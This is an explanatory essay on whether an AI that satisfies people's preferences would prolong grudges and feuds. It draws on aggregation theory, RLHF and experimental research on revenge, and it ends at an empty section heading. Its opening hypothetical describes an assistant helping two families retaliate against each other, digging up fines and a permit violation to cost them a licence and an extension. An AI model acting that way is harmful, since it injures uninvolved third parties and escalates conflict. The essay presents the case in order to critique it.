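# Preference-Satisfying AI and Human Grudges: How Giving People What They Ask For Can Prolong Conflict

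## The argument and the terms it uses

A preference-satisfying AI is an AI system that aims to give people what they want. Much of the research on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would wish, treats this aim as close to the aim of doing good. The two aims differ most clearly when people want to hurt one another.

In a hypothetical example, the Marrens' dog dies, and they are sure that their neighbour Paul Osler poisoned it. They ask an AI assistant to help them get his taxi licence revoked. The assistant finds the right office and two old speeding fines, then writes a persuasive complaint, and Osler loses the licence. The Oslers, who had nothing to do with the dog's death, ask the same assistant to help them retaliate. It discovers that the Marrens built their kitchen extension without a permit and drafts a letter to the council, which orders them to pull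 the extension down. By spring the families are asking the assistant about each other's tax returns. Both are satisfied with its help, and nobody has broken a law since the extension was built.

The families are invented, and the argument they illustrate has no single author. In steps, it runs:

1. The AI acts to satisfy people's stated preferences as far as it can.
2. Many people hold strong hostile preferences, that is, wants whose object is harm or frustration for somebody else.
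3. Satisfying one person's hostile preference gives other people new grievances.
4. So the AI prolongs the conflict.
5. A prolonged conflict is a bad outcome, even when each step satisfied more wants than it frustrated.

Step 1 is a stipulation about the machine, while steps 2 and 3 are claims about people, which psychologists can test. A grudge is a lasting hostile preference that someone holds against a particular person or group because of a past wrong. The wrong may be imaginary, as it was with the dog. Two sides are in a feud when each treats the other's last retaliation as the wrong to avenge.

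In step 4, "prolongs" has to mean that the quarrel lasts longer than it would have with no AI, or with an AI that had some other aim. The step leaves this comparison unstated, but it matters because people also feud without AI, and the Marrens might have written their complaint unaided. The assistant makes a difference if, for instance, the Marrens would otherwise have dropped the matter to avoid spending an afternoon on forms.

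Most of the philosophical difficulty is in step 5, which has two readings. On the weaker reading, the AI fails to account for long-term effects. Granting each request looks good on its own, but the feud as a whole frustrates more preferences than it satisfies, and a system that considered those effects would have stopped. On the stronger reading, the feud is bad even if it satisfies more preferences than it frustrates, because two families who spend ten years enjoying each other's misfortunes have not done well. Someone who thinks that good consists only of satisfied preferences can accept the weaker reading but has to reject the stronger.

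Kazeev and Phan (2026) make a similar argument in *Position* about people living under corrupt institutions. Bribery and favouritism can be sensible ways of coping there, so they worry that an AI that served local preferences would supply advice and scripts for carrying on, and the institutions would become more entrenched. Their case concerns corruption rather than revenge, and it rests on comparative history, with no test of an AI system. But in both arguments, people's wants are a response to a bad situation, and satisfying those wants keeps the situation going.

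### Stated, revealed and informed preferences

A stated preference is what a person says they want, in a request, a rating or a survey answer. It can differ from what the person does, and from what they would want with better information. In the weeks before the complaint went in, Ruth Marren states a preference when she tells the assistant that she wants Osler to lose his licence. The assistant writes the letter, but for three weeks she does not send it, and she crosses the road when she sees him coming. A revealed preference is the one observers infer from a person's behaviour, and hers seems to be to have nothing to do with him. She does not know that the dog ate slug pellets from her own shed. Her informed preference, which is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully and calmly, might well be to apologise for what she has been saying about him.

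An AI would behave quite differently depending on which of these it served. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists revealed and informed preferences among six possible targets for an AI, along with instructions, expressed intentions, interests and moral values. Revealed preferences are attractive because a machine can observe behaviour directly, but any stretch of behaviour fits many different sets of wants. Ruth's unsent letter could be a sign of mercy, fear, or a wish for better evidence. Behaviour also covers only the choices that people have actually faced. Informed preferences correct for ignorance and bad reasoning, but they require the AI to filter what it observes, and Gabriel adds, following David Hume, that a fully informed person may still want to harm others.

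### How AI systems come to aim at preferences

Chatbots acquire something like this aim in training, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Kazeev and Phan call the dominant technique. People compare answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by scoring each answer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

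The middle step needs a theory of how scores relate to choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, identify the most common one as Boltzmann rationality, on which the probability that a person picks option c grows exponentially with its expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here U(c) is the value of option c to the chooser, E is the average over possible outcomes, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the better option. With two answers and β = 1, an answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training starts from the observed verdicts and searches for the scores that make them most probable.

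*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) lists two variants of RLHF. Direct preference optimisation learns from the comparisons themselves, and Constitutional AI uses written principles to generate the feedback. In standard RLHF, developers pool the verdicts of many raters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that this pooling is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule under which an option earns points for every rival that a voter ranks below it. Ordinary training therefore involves aggregation, the combining of many people's preferences into one ranking or score, whether or not anyone chose a rule for it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that RLHF handles a deep moral commitment and a surface preference in the same way.

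The obliging assistant of step 1 is an idealisation, which actual chatbots approach to the extent that their training rewards pleasing whoever is asking. Raters usually judge whether a response is helpful, truthful or harmless, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that such judgements are evidence about a standard and not about the rater's own wishes. A chatbot that has learned a standard of harmlessness may well refuse to help the Marrens. Researchers also differ on what kind of preference a rating expresses. Those who applied RLHF to the language model GPT-3 wrote of "stated preferences", whereas Kazeev and Phan treat feedback given in the moment as revealed preference, because it shows what pleased the rater and can contradict what the same person says they want from an AI in general. "Stated" seems the better term, because a rating is an explicit verdict, but the contradiction is real whichever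 term is used.

Behind the training methods stands a more general view, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name preferentism and break into four theses:

- Human behaviour is approximately the maximising of satisfied preferences, which a utility function (a numerical score for each outcome) can represent.
- Rational agency is the maximising of expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
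- An AI is aligned with one person when it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- An AI is aligned with several people when it acts to satisfy their preferences in aggregate.

They describe these as a cluster of views, not a unified theory, and say that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. They reject the whole cluster and favour norms that the affected parties agree on.

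The last two theses describe different systems. One is an assistant aligned with one person at a time. It would serve Ruth Marren in one conversation and Paul Osler in another, and in each it would consider the other family's loss only as far as the user cared about it. The other is a single system serving both families, which would have to weigh Paul's livelihood against Ruth's satisfaction and might still decide in her favour. Both are preference maximisers, systems that choose whatever they expect to satisfy people's preferences most, by some stated way of counting them. The assistant has a fairly obvious defect, since it leaves out the enemy's preferences. The system that counts everyone's preferences is harder to fault, and a theorem supports it.

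### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published the result in 1955 and restated it in a paper that appears in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). It concerns choices under risk, where an action may lead to any of several outcomes. Applied to an AI acting for n people, it assumes the following:

- Each person's preferences among risky prospects are consistent. The person can rank any two, the ranking does not run in circles, and it meets the other standard axioms of expected utility theory.
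- The AI's own ranking is consistent in the same sense.
- If nobody prefers B to A and at least one person prefers A, the AI ranks A higher. If everyone is indifferent, so is the AI.
- Everyone agrees on the probabilities.

Under these conditions the AI's utility for any outcome x must take the form

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

where Uᵢ(x) is person i's utility for the outcome and the weights wᵢ are fixed positive numbers. The reason is fairly simple. Since the AI must be indifferent whenever everyone else is, its valuation of a prospect can depend only on the list of individual valuations. Each of those is an average over outcomes, weighted by probability, and so is the AI's. Up to a constant that changes no decision, a weighted sum is the only rule that fits.

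Peitler and Schlag (2024) note in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that the theorem leaves the weights open. Harsanyi argued for equal weights. He reasoned that a person with an equal chance of landing in anybody's position would choose the society with the highest average utility. Peitler and Schlag add further axioms and derive a rule that rescales each person's utility, so that their worst alternative scores 0 and their best scores 1, and then adds up the scores. Under that rule, if Ruth Marren's favourite outcome is the Oslers' ruin, she contributes a full 1 towards it.

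The assumption about probabilities can fail in feuds. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen who have agreed to a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling the duel off at 0 and dying at −5. If each puts his own chance of winning at 85%, the duel is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 to him, which is more than calling it off. Both therefore prefer to fight, and a rule that follows unanimous preference must rank the duel above peace. Yet one man will win and the other will die, so their utilities will add up to −4 whoever wins. Gilboa and colleagues argue that society should defer to unanimity only where people agree on the probabilities. In their view, the gentlemen's agreement does not justify the duel, though they do not say that the duel should not happen.

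*Servant of Many Masters* (2017) proposes a different approach for an AI with two principals, the parties on whose behalf it acts. When the principals hold different beliefs, both expect to do better than they would under fixed weights if the AI shifts its priorities over time towards whichever of them predicted events more accurately. The shift is rather like the settling of a bet. An AI working this way for the Marrens and the Oslers would end up favouring the family that had better forecast the course of the feud.

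Even where everyone agrees on the facts, the formula takes no account of what a preference is for. Five units of utility from a neighbour's ruin add as much to the sum as five from a mended roof. The neighbour's own loss is counted too, but enough satisfaction elsewhere can outweigh it. Harsanyi's way of measuring the strength of a desire does not solve this problem either. He thought a willingness to take risks was good evidence of an intense want, and gave the example of someone who risks his life to escape a government that bars him from university. If a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, Harsanyi infers that winning matters to him at least a thousand times as much as losing the $5. By the same method, if a man would risk prison to see his enemy ruined, his desire for that ruin counts as very strong.

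Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that utilities of this kind represent preferences under risk and need not measure well-being, so their sum need not measure anything good. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi. She argues that "well-being" probably had no definite numerical scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi had no earlier scale to confuse with his own. She may well be right, but her argument does little to settle whether Ruth Marren is better off at all for having ruined Paul Osler. That question is about the ranking of what is better and worse for each person, which Greaves takes as given when she asks how to put numbers on it.

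Sen and Williams make the complaint more broadly in their introduction. They write that a utilitarian who knows the total does not need to know "who is doing what to whom" to judge an action, and that individuals matter to the total much as single petrol tanks matter to a country's fuel consumption. For people in a feud, who did what to whom is nearly all that matters. Harsanyi would have left the Marrens' wish out of the total because he excluded antisocial preferences, but that exclusion is a separate rule that does not follow from the theorem.

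## What a person with a grudge wants

Excluding antisocial preferences, as Harsanyi does, requires someone to identify them. The request alone may not be enough to do so, because people who ask for the same act of revenge can want quite different things from it. Step 2 of the argument also depends on hostile preferences being common and strong, and experimenters have measured how often people will harm a stranger for no gain. The psychological evidence conflicts on whether revenge does the avenger any good.

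### Five motives for one act

Suppose a man called Venner kills Joseph Tarn's brother in a fight outside a pub. Venner serves four years for manslaughter and comes home to run his garage. Tarn wants the garage closed, and he could have any of at least five motives.

- Spite is a wish for another person's harm for its own sake. Any misfortune of Venner's would please Tarn, and a heart attack would do as well as a bankruptcy. He would have no reason to stop at the garage.
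- Envy is resentment of what somebody else has. Venner has a business and a living brother. Closing the garage would narrow the gap between the two men, and so would a large improvement in Tarn's own life.
- Retribution is a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer what he deserves. Tarn thinks that four years was too little, and the loss of the garage would make up the difference. A heart attack would be mere bad luck.
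- Deterrence is harm as a warning. Tarn wants Venner, and anyone like him, to learn that attacking his family is expensive. People have to know why the garage closed. A threat that everybody believed would work too, with no harm done.
- The wish for acknowledgement is a wish for Venner to admit what he did and that it was wrong. Closing the garage is a way to make him listen. A sincere letter might serve instead, and a heart attack would end any hope of one.

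Spite and retribution are plainly hostile preferences because their aim is harm. Envy is hostile when the person wants to pull the other down. With the last two motives, harm is only a means, and Tarn would give it up if something else got him what he wanted. But he might type the same request whichever of the five motives he had.

Writers on the subject classify the desire to harm or punish in different ways. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton use "spite" for any intrinsic motive to frustrate others' preferences, which includes vengefulness but excludes punishment that is purely a means to something else. In *Why do we punish* (2002), Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson distinguish retribution from deterrence, which aims to prevent future wrongs. Retribution responds to a past wrong and has to be proportionate to it, whether or not any future benefit follows.

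Researchers disagree about which motive usually drives revenge. McCullough (2015) argues in *What Does Revenge Want?* that it "wants deterrence". Macé and colleagues agree that deterrence probably explains why humans are vengeful, but they cite a review in which people taking revenge did not seem to have deterrence in mind and sometimes acted in ways that made no sense as deterrence. Both claims can be true if deterrence explains why people have a desire for revenge, but people taking revenge are thinking about something else, usually retribution.

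### How common hostility is

Wanting revenge is common. *The Psychosocial and Contextual Predictors of Revenge Desire and Attitudes* (McGaughey, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of students in which 64% reported having wanted revenge, 19% had acted on the wish and 1.6% had used physical violence. In a later study, 97% had thought about revenge, and again 19% had acted on it. So most people who want revenge do not take it. A helpful assistant would change that more if effort or fear of getting caught stops them than if conscience does.

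Economists have looked for hostility between people who hold no grudge. Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, paid 40 students at Tilburg University to rate magazine advertisements in fixed, anonymous pairs. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's earnings, but neither paid nor earned anything by doing so. In the open version of this "joy-of-destruction" game, students saw exactly what their partners had done to them. In the hidden version, the experimenters also destroyed a random amount, so victims could seldom be sure whom to blame. Students destroyed something in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden one.

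Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the destruction to a pleasure in being nasty, and its rarity in the open version to fear of retaliation. They have some evidence against envy as the motive. In an earlier experiment by Zizzo and Oswald, people burned others' money to even out unequal payoffs, but in this one the students who had earned least, and could expect to be poorer than their partners, did not destroy noticeably more. Abbink and Sadrieh concede that the students may still have destroyed money because they expected their partners to do it to them. Destruction was also free, so the game cannot show that anyone would pay for it.

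In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009), players paid to destroy another person's money in a game that each pair played once. They destroyed more when there was some chance that the other person would lose the money anyway, although this gave them no strategic reason to do so. Perhaps people feel less responsible for harm that might have happened anyway.

*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence, a meta-analysis of 95 studies with 24,086 participants. In each study, participants played games in which one player could reduce another's income for no financial gain. Players did so at about 30% of their opportunities. The rate was 34% in joy-of-destruction games and 23% in money-burning games, which have the same structure but allow unequal starting sums. In these two types of game, charging players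 to reduce another's income lowered the rate by about six percentage points, so a fair number of people will still pay to reduce a stranger's income.

Rates of destruction varied widely around the average, from zero in some treatments to 88% in one. Circumstances explain some of this variation. In the same two types of game, Karakostas and colleagues found less destruction when third parties could see it and when players had earned their money by a fair procedure. Whether the victim could see it made no clear difference, which fits poorly with the contrast that Abbink and Sadrieh found. But players destroyed more in games they played only once, which fits the idea that the prospect of retaliation restrains people. Scarcity may also matter. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* reports a study of herders in southern Namibia by Sebastian Prediger and colleagues, in which 40% of those from poor rangeland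 burned a partner's money, compared with about 23% of those from better land.

A different game comes closer to a grudge, because its players have something to resent. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran it with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Players in groups of four each received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so contributing helped the group but left the contributor worse off. If all four gave everything, each finished with 32 tokens, but someone who gave nothing while the others gave everything finished with 44. After seeing the contributions, members could spend tokens to fine one another, and each token spent took three from the target. The same four people played ten rounds.

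In every city, students fined people who had contributed less than they did themselves. In some cities they also fined people who had contributed as much or more, which is called antisocial punishment. It was rarest in Boston and Melbourne and heaviest in Muscat and Athens. Cooperation suffered where it was heavy, with average contributions of 18 tokens in Boston and 5.7 in Athens.

Herrmann and colleagues think that revenge is probably the reason in most places. The more a student had lost to fines in one round, the more he spent in the next on fining people who had contributed at least as much as he had. This effect was clear in seven of the cities and weak or absent in the rest. Students never learned who had fined them, so those taking revenge were guessing, presumably that the generous contributors were responsible. A desire for dominance or a dislike of do-gooders could also explain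 some of the behaviour. Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare dodging, but a correlation across 16 groups of students doesn't show what causes what.

This supports the claim in step 2 that hostile preferences are common. The evidence that they are strong is weaker, because the sums were small and a student who burns 80 cents of a stranger's money may not be willing to do anything worse. Macé and colleagues judge that an unconditional wish to do others great harm is rare in humans, whereas the wish to punish perceived wrongdoing is found everywhere. If they are right, an AI that served ordinary people would meet many more people like Tarn than sadists.

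### Whether revenge satisfies

*The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert, 2008) provides the best-known evidence that revenge does not make people feel better. Students played an investment game against three computer-simulated players they believed were other students. One simulated player urged everyone to cooperate, then stopped contributing and ended with more than twice what the real participants earned. Some participants could then fine her, paying five cents for every fifteen she lost. Others were never told about this option. A third group imagined having it and predicted how they would feel.

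Fourteen of the 15 people who could fine her did. The experimenters averaged mood ratings, from 1 (worst) to 7 (best), taken just after the game and ten minutes later. A second experiment with the game added people who watched another player impose the fine.

| | Felt, first experiment | Predicted, first experiment | Felt, second experiment | Predicted, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could punish | 3.52 | 4.53 | 3.74 | 4.43 |
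| Watched someone else punish | – | – | 4.33 | 4.39 |
| No punishment | 4.79 | – | 4.58 | – |

Those who could punish felt worse than those who could not, and worse than the forecasters expected. Yet in the first experiment, all of those who could punish believed they would have felt even worse without the chance. Carlsmith and colleagues think rumination is part of the reason. Ten minutes after the game, the punishers rated how much they were thinking about the free rider at 4.33 out of 7, compared with 2.67 for those who could not punish her. The tests of that explanation fell just short of statistical significance.

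These experiments were small, with about 15 people in each group, and compared people who had the option of revenge with people who had never thought of it. Almost everyone who had the option took it, so the experiments don't show how people feel after considering revenge and declining. The comparison is still relevant to an obliging assistant, which gives its users options they would not otherwise have had. People who only watched the punishment felt no worse than those who saw none. Someone who has an AI write the complaint is perhaps somewhere between punishing and watching, which the experiments didn't test.

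The free rider also never replied, and Mario Gollwitzer and colleagues have argued that whether revenge satisfies depends on the reply. In *What makes revenge satisfactory*, Gollwitzer and Denzler (2009) tested whether victims want to see the offender suffer, even by accident, and whether they want him to understand why he is suffering. They varied whether the offender's loss came from the victim's revenge or from chance, and whether the offender signalled that he understood the reason. They used a word-recognition task to test how readily aggressive words came to mind, as a measure of whether victims had reached their goal. The goal appeared to be met when victims had taken revenge and the offender had understood it. In-Mind's *On the dark and bright sides to vengeance* adds that revenge without this understanding did not reduce aggressive thoughts.

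Word recognition is only weak evidence of contentment, but later experiments asked people directly. The Psychologist describes work by Gollwitzer, Meder and Schmitt in which revenge satisfied victims only if the offender's message showed that he understood the punishment. The three studies in *Get the Message*, by Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer, likewise found that satisfaction depended on the offender's response. Princeton University's *Victims want to change, not just punish, offenders* (2014) describes the required response as a change in the offender's attitude. Fischer, Twardawski and colleagues compared two messages from an offender, one that restored the victim's sense of power and one that showed moral change. Both made victims more satisfied and more willing to reconcile, but the message showing moral change had a larger effect.

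Funk and colleagues also found that participants accurately predicted their own satisfaction once they knew whether the offender would acknowledge the punishment. Forecasters in the earlier experiments may have been wrong because they imagined a free rider who understood the reason for the punishment.

Other researchers have found that retaliation does improve mood. Chester and DeWall, in *Combating the sting of rejection with the pleasure of revenge*, ran six studies with 1,516 people and concluded that people who feel rejected lash out partly to feel better, and that it works. In two of the studies, rejected people who had retaliated were in as good a mood as people who had not been rejected. Rhodes (2017), in *The impact of revenge*, describes one set-up in which 156 participants received fake feedback on their essays. Those who received harsh feedback could take it out on a voodoo doll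 that stood for the reviewer, and their mood recovered fully.

This result is hard to reconcile with the view that revenge pleases only when the offender understands what it is for, because a doll cannot understand anything. Using a doll also harms no one. But people whose mood improves may not become less aggressive. Carlsmith and colleagues cite an experiment by Bushman in which insulted students who hit a punching bag were later more aggressive toward the person who had insulted them than insulted students who had not hit one.

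Timing could explain part of the conflict between these findings. *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* quotes research in which a short burst of good feeling gave way within minutes to regret and rumination, and Chester, in Well+Good's *How Taking Revenge Actually Makes You Feel*, describes a "hangover" that sets in quickly. But Carlsmith's punishers were already in a worse mood about a minute after punishing, so timing cannot explain all of it. Mixed feelings may be a better explanation. Eadeh, Peak and Lambert had people read about the killing of Osama bin Laden and, according to WashU's *Make no mistake, revenge is (bitter)sweet, study confirms*, found both good and bad feelings, because people enjoy the punishment but dislike being reminded of the original act. The same person could then give different answers depending on whether an experimenter asks mostly about irritation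 or mostly about pleasure. However, the participants in this study only read about revenge and did not take it themselves.

The evidence so far concerns insults, small sums and distant events. The closest evidence for somebody like Tarn comes from victims of crime. In *Does perpetrator punishment satisfy victims' feelings of revenge?*, Orth (2004) surveyed 174 victims several years after the trial and found that the severity of the sentence did not predict how vengeful they still felt. In a second study, he followed 31 victims from a few weeks before the trial to a few weeks after it, and a harsher sentence was associated with a fall in vengeful feelings. The relief seems real, but partial and short-lived. Meeting the offender may reduce the desire for revenge more. McGaughey and colleagues report four randomised trials of restorative justice conferences, in which victim and offender meet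 to discuss the crime. Victims who took part wanted violent revenge less than those who went through ordinary proceedings.

### Satisfied wants and satisfied people

A person's preference can be satisfied without the person feeling anything. If Tarn wants the garage closed and it closes while he is abroad, he has what he wanted, even if he never hears of it. A preference maximiser would count that as a success. It would also count the case of Carlsmith's punishers, who paid for a fine, got it and felt worse. Asking them afterwards would not help, because they believed the fine had cheered them up.

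Someone who thinks that good consists of satisfied preferences can fairly reply that people want many things besides pleasant feelings. In-Mind's *When does revenge taste sweet?* reports experiments by Gollwitzer and Bushman in which people punished a wrongdoer whether or not they expected their mood to improve. Not everyone expects much from revenge, either. Participants in *Developing conceptions of forgiveness across the lifespan* thought a victim was more likely to feel good after forgiving than after punishing, and rated punishment only a little above doing nothing. If Tarn wants justice for his brother and accepts that getting it will make him miserable, his misery does not show that he was wrong to want it. If he wants the garage closed because he thinks he will then be able to sleep, his want rests on a prediction that may well be false. Satisfying the second want is therefore poor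 evidence that he is better off, though whether such a want would survive reflection is a separate question.

The act Tarn requests may also fail to achieve his aim. Suppose the assistant gets the garage closed through an anonymous complaint to the council. That would satisfy spite, and perhaps a desire for retribution, but it would not deter anyone, because nobody would connect the closure with the killing. If Tarn wanted acknowledgement, he would probably be further from it than before, since Venner would have a grievance of his own and would not know that Tarn expects him to be sorry. Ruth Marren's position is worse, because Paul Osler did not poison her dog and no penalty can make him truthfully confess to it.

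Sometimes the aim can be met without harming anyone. In *But Thanks to God, I Learned to Forgive Them*, a study of revenge fantasies among Indian Muslim women, some participants who had been belittled for years wanted to take revenge by succeeding. McCullough hopes for institutions that would meet the need for deterrence by other means. But the women in the study who had suffered sexual abuse often wanted the perpetrator to be physically harmed, and some people want the suffering itself and will accept no substitute.

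An assistant could ask Tarn which kind of case his is. If it asks only how he will feel afterwards, he will probably predict badly, as Carlsmith's forecasters did. Funk's participants did better when they knew how the offender would respond, so the assistant might get a better answer by asking whether he would still want the garage closed if Venner never learned why.

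## How one act of revenge leads to the next

Step 3 of the argument is that satisfying one person's hostile preference gives other people new grievances. If Tarn gets the garage closed, Venner loses his living and has a new reason to hate Tarn. Whether he acts on it is a question about human behavior that would arise even without AI. Experiments suggest that revenge does lead to more revenge, though less reliably than step 3 implies, and that many people avoid starting a feud when they can see one coming.

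### Why retaliation repeats

People seem to feel the harm they suffer more than the harm they do. Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003) measured this in *Two Eyes for an Eye*, where six pairs of volunteers took turns pressing on each other's finger. A motor gave the first press, at 0.25 newtons, about the weight of 25 grams. Each person had instructions to press exactly as hard as the other had just pressed, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force rose in every pair, by an average of 38% a turn.

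The experimenters then asked 12 other people, one at a time, to reproduce a force that a motor had applied to one of their fingers. They pressed much too hard with their other hand, but were far more accurate with a joystick that controlled the motor. Shergill and colleagues conclude that the brain predicts the feel of the body's own movements and discounts it, so a force feels about half as strong to the person producing it. Two children who each insist that the other hit harder may both be reporting what they felt.

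This mechanism probably doesn't extend far beyond touch. It barely appeared when people used a joystick, and sending a letter to the council is more like using a joystick than pressing with a finger. The bias could still arise in other ways. For example, Tarn notices his brother's absence every day, but he would not be there when Venner opened the council's letter. Scientific American's *How Conflicts Escalate* reports research at the University of Chicago in which people retaliated against selfishness more than they rewarded generosity, even when the selfishness was an illusion.

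Each side also sees the other's act as the start of the quarrel. Tarn counts from his brother's death. Venner, who has served his sentence, might count from the day the inspector came to the garage. He would then see anything he did to Tarn as the second act, and therefore fair. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014), in *Cycles of Conflict*, describe disagreement about who started it as a pervasive feature of conflict.

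Once people expect hostility, they read accidents as attacks. If Venner's tow truck clipped Tarn's wall, Tarn would be unlikely to believe it was an accident, whereas a stranger would exchange insurance details with Venner. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give a much larger example from Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives had fought a series of civil wars since the 1850s. In 1948 the murder of a Liberal leader, Jorge Eliécer Gaitán, brought mobs onto the streets of Bogotá. Conservatives took the unrest for a Liberal move against them, and all-out civil war followed.

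Finally, relatives and friends join in. Venner may not want to continue the feud, but he has a brother who might, and his mechanics have lost their wages. Game theory may also help explain why groups are more prone to feuds than pairs. According to the Max Planck Society's *An eye for an eye, a tooth for a tooth*, two people should not, in theory, get into a vendetta, because the sensible response to somebody who won't cooperate is to stop cooperating with him. In a larger group, withdrawing also hurts the people who did nothing wrong, so everyone has a reason to single out the offender and hurt him instead.

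### Harm returned for harm received

The simplest model of a feud has one number in it:

harm returned = k × harm received

If the first act does harm h₀ and both sides use the same k, the act n turns later does harm kⁿh₀. A feud that starts with a harm of 100 develops as follows.

| k | Harm done by the eighth reply | Total harm if the feud carries on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 17 | Approaches 500 |
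| 1 | 100 | Grows by 100 every turn |
| 1.38 | 1,315 | Grows faster every turn |

The last row uses the rate of escalation that Shergill and colleagues measured. Their opening press of 0.25 newtons, growing by 38% each turn for eight turns, reaches about 3.3 newtons, or 13 times the original force. This fits the average rise of 3.2 newtons that they observed, even though nobody in the experiment was trying to escalate.

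When k is below 1, the feud dies out, but it can do a lot of damage first. The total harm is 1/(1 − k) times the first harm, which is five times at k = 0.8 and twenty times at k = 0.95. A modest change in how people respond can therefore make a large difference to the total harm, even if the feud would have ended anyway. The two sides can also have different values of k. The feud dies out if the product of the two values is below 1, so one fairly forbearing side can be enough to end it. For example, if Venner returns one and a half times the harm he receives and Tarn returns half, each full exchange multiplies the harm by 0.75.

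The model assumes that every harm gets a reply, as the finger experiment required. Outside the laboratory, people can choose not to retaliate. If victims reply with probability p, the average harm is multiplied by p × k each turn, so at k = 1.38 a feud tends to shrink unless victims reply more than 72% of the time.

It is also doubtful that k is constant. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations in the field*, studied how people respond when strangers break social norms. Worse violations did not draw more punishment, but they did make people worry more about retaliation. If victims in a feud behave like these bystanders, their retaliation will at some point stop increasing in proportion to the harm.

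### Feuds in the laboratory

Economists have measured how often people retaliate when punished. Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, used a version of the group-project game that Herrmann and colleagues later ran in 16 cities. He added a stage after the fines, in which students learned how much each of the others had fined them and could fine those people back. He changed the players' identifying numbers every round, so nobody could single out the same person in the next round.

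Students who joined a new group of strangers each round retaliated against about a quarter of the 136 fines they received. Of these retaliatory fines, 55% matched the original, 13% exceeded it and the rest were smaller. With the chance of retaliation (p) near 0.25 and its size relative to the original fine (k) usually 1 or less, most quarrels would end after the first fine.

The prospect of retaliation did more damage than the retaliation itself. In the tenth and last round, students contributed an average of 1.8 of their 20 tokens when nobody could issue fines and 3.1 when students who were fined could fine back. In a control session where they could not fine back, the average was 9.3. Only 12 students took part in that session, so the figure is rough. A plausible explanation is that students were reluctant to fine free riders who could retaliate, and the free riders kept contributing little.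 The final article, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), reports that groups earned less with both kinds of fine than with none.

Victims in that game could retaliate only once. In *Feuds in the Laboratory*, Nikiforakis and Engelmann let players go on fining each other for as many stages as they chose, so nobody could escape revenge by striking last. Players mostly behaved in ways that prevented feuds. But Nikiforakis and Engelmann report in *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds* (2011) that when a feud could continue from one round into the next, people punished free riders far less, and cooperation and earnings fell progressively below those of groups in which nobody could avenge a fine.

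Retaliation becomes more likely when people disagree about what is fair. Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012), in *Normative conflict and feuds*, gave some players a larger benefit from the common project than others, so players could reasonably defend either equal contributions or equal earnings as fair. Fines were then much more likely to provoke counter-fines and start feuds. The threat of feuds kept people contributing, but the feuds cost players as much as they gained from the extra cooperation. This setup is closer to real life than a game with one obvious free rider. Tarn thinks four years was too short a sentence for manslaughter, while Venner presumably thinks he has been punished enough.

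Families also discuss what to do, which might calm them down. Kamei and Tabero (2025) compared individuals with teams of three who talked before making joint decisions. Where counter-punishment was possible, fines brought only modest benefits for both individuals and teams.

Other games produce far more retaliation. In the game in *Vendettas*, by Bolle, Tan and Zizzo, two players each start with some chance of winning a prize and can reduce the other's chance. Selfish players who thought ahead would leave each other alone, but the players reached the worst possible outcomes in 60% to 80% of cases, whether their starting chances were equal or unequal. The version published in 2014 puts the figure at two thirds and adds that cooling-off periods reduced aggression. *Behavioral types of the dark side* (Bolle and Tan, 2021) notes that giving players another outlet for their feelings also reduced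 feuding.

The figures of a quarter of fines and two thirds of games differ partly because the first is for single replies and the second is for how whole quarrels end. The situations differ too. Nikiforakis's students were often fining people who had let the group down, and they could not carry a grudge forward, while Bolle's players each faced a single opponent in a contest that only one of them could win.

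A small incentive may be enough to make people attack when they would otherwise hold back. *Pointless vendettas* (2009) describes a ten-round game between two groups of four, in which players could pay to reduce the earnings of people in the other group but gained nothing by it. They did so at only 13% of opportunities, apparently because they feared retaliation. When the experimenters introduced a purely symbolic reward, the rate rose to 40%.

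These results support a weaker version of step 3. An act of revenge raises the chance of another, but a single victim often does not retaliate. Retaliation can be more likely when several people could carry it out. If each of five relatives has a one-in-four chance of retaliating, independently of the rest, there is a 76% chance that at least one of them will. At Shergill's k of 1.38, that is just enough to keep the feud growing, but with four relatives it would shrink. The two figures come from very different experiments and the calculation is only an illustration, but it suggests why a family might keep up a feud that most of its members would have dropped.

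### Feuds that start by mistake

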